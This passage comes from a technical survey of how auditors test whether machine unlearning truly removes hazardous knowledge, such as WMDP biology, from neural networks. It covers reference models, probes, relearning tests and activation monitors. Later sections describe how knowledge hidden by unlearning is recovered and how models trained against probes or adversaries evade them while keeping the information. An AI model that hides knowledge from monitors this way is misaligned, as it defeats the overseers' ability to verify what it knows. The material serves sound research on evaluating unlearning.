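M₂ was negative for all four main methods at all three forget-set sizes, and significantly so in 10 of the 12 cases. The two non-significant results came from gradient ascent on the two smaller forget sets. A fifth method, which trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set, gave significant negative values at all three sizes. The gaps were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047 for the four main methods.

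Gaps this small could come from the formula itself, which subtracts a median from a mean. Suppose five retained records have similarities of 1.000, 1.000, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.990. Their median is 0.999, but the one low value pulls their mean down to 0.9976. If five forgotten records had the same similarities, M₂ would be −0.0014, a typical value in the study, even though the two groups did not differ. Cosma and Finke report that their retained records have such a tail of low values. When they subtracted the mean instead, only 3 of the 12 combinations remained significant and 5 changed sign.

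They defend the median by checking pairs of reference models, for which M₂ centred approximately on zero, and this is some evidence against a built-in bias. However, the models in those pairs had different seeds, unlike the pairs in the main experiment, so a bias of one thousandth could have gone unnoticed. The firmest results are the three that hold in both versions: NegGrad+ on the smallest forget set, and SCRUB and retain-set training on the largest.

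The second measure, M₄, needs no reference model. For each forgotten record, the auditor finds the retained record most similar to it inside the unlearned model. The auditor does the same for every retained record, excluding the record itself. M₄ is the share of retained records whose nearest neighbour is no closer than the forgotten record's. If a forgotten record has a similarity of 0.97 to its nearest neighbour, and 730 of 1,000 retained records have a similarity of 0.97 or less to theirs, its M₄ is 0.73.

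A forgotten record that blends in with the rest should score about 0.50 on average. Cosma and Finke take a higher score as a sign of memorisation and a lower one as a sign that unlearning pushed the record away from the rest. On the tabular data, M₄ averaged 0.51 to 0.54 and never differed significantly from 0.50. Most of the variation was between datasets. M₄ was about 0.60 on the breast cancer data, but reference models that had never seen the forgotten records gave similar values. Without a reference model, an auditor would have mistaken a property of the data for memorisation, so M₄ does not fully remove the need for one.

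The same caution applies to the most striking result, which comes from a network trained to classify photographs of faces by gender. M₄ for all the pictures of selected people was 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, and no method lowered it to 0.50. This may mean that the network had memorised individuals, but the proper comparison is with a network that was never trained on pictures of them.

Carrying M₂ over to language models would be difficult. Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its features, and these differ between seeds, so the original and the reference had to share a seed. Even a shared seed was not enough when the researchers trained in small random batches, as developers of large models do, and M₂ turned positive for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke say that M₂ does not suit models as large as today's large systems. Their closest test to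 a language model used Bio_ClinicalBERT, a network that fills in missing words in medical notes, where M₂ on the middle-sized forget set ranged from −0.048 for NegGrad+ to +0.033 for retain-set training.

### Ten ignorant models instead of one

A different similarity measure avoids the problem of coordinates. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares patterns of similarity instead of the activations themselves. If X and Y hold two models' activations for the same pictures, one picture per row, then

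CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar the first model's representations of two pictures are. CKA is high when both models group the pictures the same way, even if they use different coordinates. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) applied CKA to image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of pictures in 1,000 categories. The unlearned models' accuracies approached those of the retrained model, but by CKA every unlearned model was still more similar to the original model than to the retrained one.

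A low CKA with one retrained model could be due to chance in that model's training. Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten reference models with different seeds and measured how much they differed from one another. On the forgotten pictures, CKA between pairs of references was mostly between 0.78 and 0.84. They resampled the ten models 10,000 times and counted an unlearned model as detectably different if it fell outside the references' range in at least 95% of the samples. An extra reference model, held out as a check, fell outside the range in only 0.09% of the samples.

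Models from all seven unlearning methods fell outside the range of the reference models every time. The original model's average CKA with the references was 0.58, and the best method reached only 0.63. Three other measures also separated every method from the references, including the direction in which unlearning moved the average activation on the forgotten pictures. Yong and colleagues conclude that a model outside the range differs from one that never saw the data, but they don't treat falling inside the range as proof that a model has forgotten.

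An unlearned model can differ from one that never saw the data without having retained the knowledge, as the reported figures show. By CKA, the two versions of POUR were the closest to the references on forgotten pictures, yet a linear probe recovered aeroplanes from POUR-P more accurately than from any other unlearned model. SCRUB was less similar to the references, with a CKA of 0.52, but the probe did hardly better on it than on the reference. Amnesiac was almost completely unlike the references, at 0.09, and the probe still reached 74.7%. CKA measures the arrangement of all the activations together, while the probe needs only one usable boundary. An auditor looking for hazardous knowledge should give more weight to the probe, and use CKA mainly to check whether the unlearned model is in a state that ordinary training without the data would produce.

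### Removal leaves marks of its own

Unlearning can also overshoot. In some of Cosma and Finke's image networks, M₄ was close to 0.50 before unlearning, so there was little sign of memorisation to remove. NegGrad+ then lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.16, which made the forgotten pictures stand out from the retained ones. Kaleem's suppressed language models also overshot, ranking a person's true birth city far lower than a model that had never learned it did.

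In language models, unlearning can leave traces even in answers to prompts unrelated to the forget set. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether an answer came from an original model or its unlearned version. The classifier could exceed 90% accuracy even on these prompts. They tested RMU and NPO on four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

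Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, describes two versions of the classifier. One receives the written answer after a separate model has converted it to a vector. The other receives the activations just before the output scores, combined over all the answer's tokens. Both use a small two-layer neural network to make the decision. Half of the training prompts came from WMDP and half from MMLU, and this mixture was essential. When the researchers trained the text version on WMDP prompts alone, its accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 95% on WMDP but only 52% on MMLU, where guessing gives 50%.

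NPO was easy to detect from the text alone, with 99% to 100% accuracy on Zephyr-7B, because it degrades a model's writing in general. RMU was harder to detect. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists accuracies of 54% for Zephyr-7B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Yi-34B, which match the text results in Papernotes' summary. With activations, accuracy was generally above 90% for all four models.

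RMU's effect on the activations first appears where the method changed the weights. Chen and colleagues found the direction in which the activations vary most and compared the two versions of a model along it. For RMU, they saw no shift at the final layer but a clear one in earlier layers, including layer 13 of Yi-34B. The classifier can still work at the final layer because it is nonlinear and can use differences that don't show up along a single direction.

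These experiments compare unlearned models with the originals, not with models that never saw the forget set. A model retrained from scratch without that data would also write and compute differently from the original, and a classifier could presumably learn to recognise it too. The results show that unlearning changes a model on unrelated text, but not that the change differs from the effect of never having seen the data. Testing this would require training the classifier on both unlearned and retrained models. An outsider would also have only the released model, with no original for comparison, and would depend on a classifier trained on other models. Such transfer worked reasonably well from three of the four models but poorly from Llama.

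Deepak, Mou and colleagues argue in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an adversary may be able to infer which items a developer removed even when the knowledge itself can't be retrieved. This is a serious problem for private data but matters less for hazardous biology, since developers often announce that they have removed it. The attack could still reveal which details they considered most dangerous.

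The marks that unlearning leaves on a model can cause false alarms in an audit, especially with membership probes like those used on TOFU and MUSE. A probe for correct answers is less prone to them, because damage that affects all hazardous questions alike does not indicate which answer is right.

### Filtered models as ready-made references

The models from *Deep Ignorance* are the closest thing to a public set of reference models for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released an unfiltered model and several filtered ones, all with the same architecture and size. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens richer in scientific and instructional material, repeating some documents for the filtered models to keep the totals equal. None had chat training, so refusals should rarely complicate the results.

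With these models, an auditor could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and then train the same correct-answer probe on the original, the unlearned version and a filtered model, using the same questions and split. The formula above would then give the retained share. The auditor would need the harder versions of the exam, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard biology questions, only a few points above the 46% scored by always picking the longest answer.

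Models trained on filtered data have been proposed as a tool for studying unlearning, though the proposal leaves open what ignorance looks like inside a network. These models also resist relearning much better than models with safeguards added after training, which suggests that their ignorance is more thorough.

Filtering errors can bias the comparison in either direction. If hazardous documents slip through, the reference model can answer some of the hazardous questions, and the audit underestimates what the unlearned model has retained. If the filter removes too much, the reference model also lacks some harmless biology, and the audit counts ordinary knowledge as hazardous residue. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the second error is more likely with their models. An auditor can roughly gauge its size by using two reference models, one trained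 with the weaker filter, which dropped 4.96% of the documents in the last stage of training, and one with the stronger filter, which dropped 9.36%. If the audit's conclusion depends on which filter was used, the evidence for it is weak.

Models trained on token-filtered data are also imperfect references. Rathi and Radford point out that if the medical tokens stay in the input, the model still reads them as context and may form useful representations of them. A model trained with those tokens blanked out is a cleaner reference, but unlike an ordinary model, it has learned from text full of gaps.

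### What stands in the way for frontier models

The main obstacle is computation, since a true reference model needs a second full training run. A developer that wanted to audit biology, cybersecurity and chemistry separately would need three extra runs. Filtering the data takes far less computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much as training the model.

When retraining isn't feasible, *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and disclosing the substitution. A smaller filtered model from the same family is an obvious candidate, but it would also be worse at working out answers from general science. That would make the baseline too low, and auditors would mistake some of the large model's reasoning for residual knowledge. A better substitute may exist when the hazardous material enters only in post-training, because the developer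 can repeat that stage without it and compare the two models. Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro were such a pair, though both probably kept what K3 had learned.

Training runs also differ by chance, and a developer that can barely afford one reference model will not train several more to measure the variation. This is less of a problem for probes than for direct comparisons of activations, because an auditor can fit a new probe to each model and compare the accuracies without matching the models' coordinates. But the accuracies still vary with the training run and the choice of questions. If two probes each score about 30% on half of WMDP's biology questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 5 points, assuming independent errors. With a single reference model, the auditor cannot tell how much to add for variation between training runs.

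## Whether decodable traces are knowledge the model can use

If a probe finds the right answers more often in an unlearned model than in a reference model, the answers are decodable from the unlearned model. An auditor needs separate evidence for each of two further claims: that the model's own computation uses this information, and that the knowledge can return to the model's behaviour.

Experiments on grammar have shown that a model can carry information without using it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models used information to recognise medical questions and refuse them, although they had no knowledge to recover. Knowledge can also return after probes have found little. Linear probes on the RMU version of Zephyr barely beat guessing, yet Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered most of the model's lost accuracy on one set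 of questions by training it on others.

### Removing information to see whether it matters

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses what a probe can read. They worked with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations and then deleted the direction the probe relied on. If that direction is w, a vector of length one, the activation h becomes

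h − (w · h) w

They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. A fall in word-prediction accuracy would suggest that BERT had been using the property.

Deleting directions does some damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

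| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
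| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 4. Removing information about grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions at random did almost as much harm, so the evidence that BERT uses these relations is weaker than the drop suggests.

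Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. A language model might similarly use a fact on one kind of prompt but not on another.

### When the probe finds the wrong thing

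Amnesic probing works only if the probe has found the property itself and not a feature correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may rely on correlated features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy.

Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first tracks correctness and the second tracks length. Correct answers lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and wrong ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry alone separates them perfectly, but the nearest points are only 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally keeps all four points 1.41 units away. With enough training and no penalty on large weights, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, so a probe trained this way would rely partly on length.

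Deleting its direction doesn't remove the information about correctness. The points at (3, −1) and (−3, 1) remain far apart, while the other two now coincide. A second deletion removes everything left, including length. If the model had used only length, its performance would collapse, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had used correctness.

Kumar and colleagues saw similar damage in experiments with real text. When they applied the same deletion method to classifiers that did not use an unwanted concept, the classifiers either began to use the concept or became less accurate at their main task. A drop in performance therefore doesn't reliably show that a model was using the deleted information. A model that shows no drop may still use the information in a nonlinear form that linear probes miss.

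Amnesic probing is also of little use once unlearning has reduced a model's exam score to chance, because the score can hardly fall further. To test whether such a model could still use the information, researchers have to restore something that unlearning removed.

### Putting features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this with image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on a large general collection of pictures, fine-tuned it on ten categories, and used 12 methods to make it forget one category (birds in one dataset, petrol pumps in another).

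To find what the network had learned about birds and petrol pumps, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few features chosen from a large set. They picked the 20 features that best identified birds and the 40 that best identified petrol pumps. Deleting a category's features from the original network cut its accuracy on that category by 83 to 99 points and changed its accuracy on the other categories by less than one point, so the original network did use those features.

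They then ran each picture through both networks and changed those features in the unlearned one:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If the later layers then recognised the category, the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it. The table gives the accuracy at the best of three layers for some of the methods.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, after restoration | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, after restoration |
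|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained without the category | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |

The last row is a problem for this interpretation. The retrained network may well have had useful features for birds, because it started from the pretrained one, which had probably seen them. But its retraining included no pictures labelled "bird", and restoration still made it give that label almost every time. The inserted values may be responsible for this. If a feature has the value 2 in the original network and 0 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 20, ten times its original value. Such extreme values could rule out the other nine categories, leaving only "bird".

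The bird signal also came from the original network, so a high restored accuracy shows that the later layers can turn a strong bird signal into the right label, but not that the unlearned network still produces one. EU-K's zero is also ambiguous, because the method resets some layers, which may no longer recognise features taken from the original.

### Recovery without new biology

Researchers have recovered knowledge from language models without supplying the answers. In the RMU version of Zephyr, correcting the activations without further training restored about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. The correction was the same for every question, so it could not have contained the answers. Much of RMU's effect is therefore shallow, as one might expect from a method that overwhelms the activations for hazardous text with a large fixed vector. Part of the effect may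 go deeper, because the corrected model wrote coherently again but still gave different answers from the original.

A 2026 replication tested the same kind of correction on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The correction recovered 57% and 61% of the lost biology accuracy in two RMU models, 64% in an NPO model and 19% in a fourth model. Recovery was not confirmed in the other two. The NPO result is hard to interpret because that model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. Removing the tendency to refuse restored nothing in the one model where the researchers could test it properly, so refusal was not what prevented that model from answering correctly.

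Training on unrelated maths problems had a larger effect. It raised one RMU model's biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. In a model unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain loss, the biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score rose too, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Apparently, unlearning had damaged that model's general abilities and the training repaired them.

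These scores overstate how much usable knowledge returned. In a small sample of questions that the two RMU models got right only after their activations were corrected, the written reasoning supported the right answer 40% of the time for one model and 47% for the other. Even on questions the models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer only about 60% of the time.

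Unrelated training should not restore biology knowledge to a model that never learned it, and O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this with their filtered models. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text left those models' biothreat scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in models that had learned the material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its small networks, which were simple enough to interpret directly, unrelated training consistently moved the weights along the line of the earlier erasure, which random drift would not do.

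### Why the facts must be independent

Training on biology is harder to interpret, because it may teach the model the answers. In an ordinary relearning test, even a model without the knowledge eventually learns the material, so the auditor has to decide how fast a model must learn it to suggest that the knowledge was already there. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by training on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others that cannot be inferred from them. If the model recovers facts it wasn't retrained on, it must still have had them.

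Their definition of removal is strict. Take the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. With Y as the answer, θ as the original weights and U as the unlearning procedure, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Deeb and Roger used RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers to make Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of facts. They then retrained each unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts from the original training data, including WMDP questions chosen to overlap less with each other, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

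That ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model with a ratio of 88% would score about 62%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge and guessed every answer would still have a ratio of about 36%.

Two experiments with invented birthdays support the method. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on questions about the rest, so the training taught it little about those. In the second, the researchers took a model that had learned the birthdays in its lower half and hid them by unlearning them only in its upper half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

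However, when they unlearned birthdays across the whole model, gradient ascent and training on wrong answers left recovery ratios below 35%. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about its fictional authors, so success on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous biology knowledge.

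Independence is harder to guarantee for real exam questions, and training on them can also improve exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues found that a disturbance of the activations, fitted on 32 questions, raised their filtered models' scores when the options appeared together but not when the models judged each answer separately. They suspect it induced a general strategy for multiple-choice exams. Running Deeb and Roger's test on a filtered model would show how much of the recovery comes from such effects. The test can also miss hidden knowledge if unlearning concealed each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not release the others.

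### How filtered and unlearned models resist relearning

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained more resistant than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier work had consistently undone such added safeguards within a few hundred steps.

Three studies of smaller models measured how much training was needed to match an unfiltered model's prediction error on the removed subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared ways of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Matching the unfiltered model took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after document filtering, and 92 million after their own method, which confines biology to a few parts of the network and deletes those parts after training.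 Rathi and Radford ran a similar comparison for medicine. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained on filtered text and, at regular intervals, took a step of gradient ascent on the medical documents they had removed.

The table gives the training each model needed as a multiple of what document filtering required in the same study.

| Study | Parameters | RMU | Document filtering | Token removal | The study's own method |
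|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 0.15 | 1 | not tested | 1.1 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 0.67 | 1 | 8.7 | token removal |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 1.5, on a filtered model | 1 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

Filtering outperforms RMU in every direct comparison, though by very different margins. The number of tokens a model needs to catch up varies even more. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 0.1 million, perhaps because their models had trained on educational web pages and the test used medical papers, so a model could catch up largely by learning how such papers are written.

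Their strongest result is also hard for auditors to interpret. The model trained with gradient ascent needed 20 times as much training to relearn medicine as a model that had only had the documents filtered out. Part of this gap may exist because gradient ascent removed medical knowledge that the filter missed. But gradient ascent could also have made the network harder to train on medicine, in which case slow relearning would not be evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. By the end of the longest runs, the gradient ascent model did no worse on medical questions than one trained with token removal.

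Relearning can be slow for other reasons. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some unlearning methods delayed recovery on WMDP biology only when training used small steps. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered little because their general abilities had collapsed, whereas the version unlearned with RMU, which did less general damage, regained 27 percentage points. An auditor should therefore try several training settings and check that the model still works on other subjects. The size of the gain also depends on the starting score, so it can mislead. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) instead compares final accuracy on held-out questions between models that started with equal scores.

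Unlearning may last longer with newer methods. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that older methods mostly change directions in the network that later fine-tuning changes back. Its method avoids those directions. After relearning, the probability of the forgotten answers stayed 4 to 40 times further below its original level than with the best older method. The ratio is so large partly because the older methods achieved little on biology under the study's strict limit on side effects.

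### Reading the two results together

Measurements of a model's internals can partly predict how much forgotten knowledge relearning will recover. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge was inside each model. This measure had a correlation of 0.35 with later recovery across all the models, and of 0.45 to 0.71 among models unlearned by the same method. It did not predict which facts would return.

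The two tests can give different results for the same model. Yong and colleagues retrained their image classifiers on five pictures of the forgotten category. A probe had done much better on the SSD model than on the reference model, and the SSD model recovered sooner than networks that had never seen the category. The Amnesiac model had an even higher probe score but did not recover within the time allowed. The SCRUB model's probe score was almost the same as the reference model's, yet it recovered within four or five passes through the data. However, its accuracy on every other category was then 0%, and a network that assigned every picture to the forgotten category would get the same result.

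The table assumes a correct-answer probe, a suitable reference model and a relearning test that leaves general abilities intact.

| Probe, compared with the reference | Relearning | What the auditor should infer |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Faster than the reference, or untrained facts return | The model has kept the knowledge, and its outputs conceal it. |
| Better | No faster, and untrained facts stay lost | Traces remain, but this training did not restore their use. Other training might, so the model has not passed. |
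| No better | Faster than the reference, or untrained facts return | The weights hold knowledge that the probe could not read. The clean probe result should not count in the model's favour. |
| No better | About the same as the reference | The results fit erasure or ignorance, within the limits of the probes and training tried. |
| No better | Much slower than the reference | The model may resist training or be damaged. Slowness alone is not evidence of ignorance. |

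Without a reference model, the auditor cannot judge whether relearning is unusually fast. The return of independent facts is then the most useful evidence, because it does not depend on speed.

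## What happens to a probe when a model is trained against it

Most of the probes described so far were run on models whose training had never involved a probe. Gao and colleagues tracked such a probe during unlearning. As they trained an image classifier to forget aeroplanes using random labels, the classifier's accuracy on aeroplanes fell to almost zero within the first few steps, while the accuracy of a linear probe on its features hardly changed throughout. The training did not reward a low probe score, so the score was good evidence of what the features still contained.

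If the developer adds the probe's score to the training objective, so that the model's loss falls when the probe detects less hazardous knowledge, the score will almost certainly drop. But the drop will be much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than if the model had not been trained against the probe. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Removing the knowledge would lower the score, but so would any change to the activations that stops this particular probe from detecting it. Training favours whichever change lowers the loss most easily, and changing how the knowledge is represented is probably easier than removing it from the weights.

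### An adversary that fell to chance

Research on fairness ran into this problem early. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted a network to analyse tweets without encoding the author's race, gender or age. A small recurrent network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a vector. One classifier used the vector for the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet's emojis were positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the protected attribute from the same vector. The adversary learned to predict as well as it could, while the encoder minimised

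encoder loss = task loss − λ × adversary loss

The encoder therefore gained whenever the adversary failed, and λ set how much that mattered.

The data had equal numbers of each label, so guessing would be right half the time. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50%, and after 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. Luck cannot explain the difference from 50%, because guessing on their development set of 10,000 tweets has a standard error of only half a percentage point. On tweets that the encoder had not seen in training, accuracy was 59.7%.

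Without the adversary, a new classifier predicted race with 64.5% accuracy, so adversarial training removed about three fifths of the advantage over guessing. Larger adversaries, larger values of λ and teams of adversaries helped in some experiments, but none removed the signal completely. Five adversaries gave the best result for race, lowering the classifier's accuracy to 54.8%. With λ at 5, the network could no longer do the main task in that experiment.

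Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising. One likely reason for it is that the adversary learns from an encoder that keeps changing, so it is always a little out of date, while the new classifier could train on a fixed encoder for as long as needed. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should not trust the adversary's score and should check the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

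A newly trained classifier can also mislead. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), with Elazar as a co-author, repeated the 2018 paper's experiments on gender and age. On tweets by other authors in the same collection, the new classifiers were right 53% to 54% of the time, significantly better than chance. The gender classifier scored 52.6% on a newly collected set of tweets by 100 authors, not significantly different from chance, and 49.3% on hotel reviews. Classifiers trained on the encoder without an adversary also mostly failed on new collections. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned quirks of one sample. They did not retest race, and they described their results as separate from the 2018 paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove what it targets.

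A model can also pass a removal test by losing the information it needs for its task. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tried 51 ways of removing demographic information from a model that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.84 on the medical task, and a probe could read the demographic label with an AUROC of 0.96. A model with constant output passed the removal test perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.50 on both. Three versions trained against a team of adversaries kept most of their medical accuracy, but their demographic AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.77. Only the strongest version passed on the test data, and it had failed on the development data. Nonlinear probes also found demographic information that linear ones missed.

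One alternative to an adversary is to penalise statistical dependence directly. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce a vector Z from an activation X, and a decoder to rebuild X from Z and the unwanted label C together:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence between Z and C

If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is fully independent of C, then Z contains everything in X except C, and no probe of any kind can predict C from Z. This guarantee assumes that C is independent of everything else worth keeping, and ordinary training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal. The guarantee also applies only to the new vector, Z. The language model that produced X keeps its weights and any knowledge stored in them.

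### Four reasons why a score falls

A lower probe score after unlearning could therefore have several explanations. Unlearning may have erased the knowledge. The knowledge may still be present but encoded differently, so that the old probe misses it. Unlearning may have scrambled the activations as a side effect, as RMU does on hazardous text. Or the old probe may no longer fit the model because an ordinary update, unrelated to the forget set, changed its activations.

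It helps to compare a frozen probe, which stays fixed as the model changes, with a refitted probe, which the auditor retrains on the changed model.

| Cause | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased knowledge | Falls | Falls to the reference model's level | The model relearns no faster than the reference |
| Moved encoding | Falls | Recovers | Training rewarded a low score on the old probe |
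| Scrambled activations | Falls | Stays low or recovers in part | Probes for harmless neighbouring subjects fall too |
| Stale probe | Falls | Recovers | The old probe also falls after harmless fine-tuning |

These patterns are only typical, since a refitted linear probe also misses an encoding that has become nonlinear.

Scrambling is the easiest cause to mistake for erasure. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that most unlearning methods disrupt general features shared by harmful and harmless abilities, and that fine-tuning easily reverses the damage. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from exam technique, such as picking the longest option. The longest option was correct for 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions on which a recovery attempt raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions. Probing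 for material the model was meant to retain helps to detect scrambling. Yong and colleagues did this with their image classifiers and interpreted one pattern of scores as broad disruption instead of selective forgetting.

### How ordinary updates make a probe stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often a probe goes stale when nobody is trying to defeat it. He trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then froze the probes and applied routine updates to the models. These included quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

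| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 in AUROC | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Duan suggests that a narrow property may be easier to displace than a broad one such as harmfulness. If so, probes for individual facts could also be fragile, although the study did not test any.

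In a sample of 42 cases, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The model still contained the information but represented it differently. Adding the same amount to every score cannot change AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks the texts. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed the activations in a way that altered the ranking, for example by rotating the direction that separated the two classes.

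Duan also repaired the old probes without labels. He ran the same texts through both versions of a model, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, whereas random maps and maps fitted on mismatched texts made the probes worse. The standard was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, but the probes for personal data returned almost exactly to their original level.

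Unlearning is usually a form of fine-tuning, so these results apply to it. If an auditor trains a probe on the original model and runs it unchanged on the unlearned one, the probe's score could easily fall by 0.05 or more even if the model retains every fact. Running the same probe on a harmlessly fine-tuned copy of the original would show how large a drop to expect from drift alone.

### Training against a decoder that keeps learning

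A developer may reasonably want to train against a probe, because a method that ignores the activations often leaves knowledge in them. PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), the training method from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, attaches decoders like those in the paper's leakage tests to four layers and adds their prediction error on the forget text to the usual objective:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average decoder loss

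The minus sign means that the model is rewarded when the decoders do badly. The objective requires each decoder to be the best possible one for the current model.

This requirement limits how the model can raise the decoder's loss. A decoder with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, so the best decoder's average loss cannot exceed log n for a vocabulary of n tokens, or about 10.4 for the 32,000 tokens of Llama-2. The model can push the loss towards that limit only by making the text harder to predict from its activations. The loss of an out-of-date decoder has no such limit, because the model can change how its activations encode the text, without losing any information, and so cause the decoder to assign high probability to the wrong tokens. In practice a developer can train the decoders only for a limited time, so PARS will fall somewhere between these cases.

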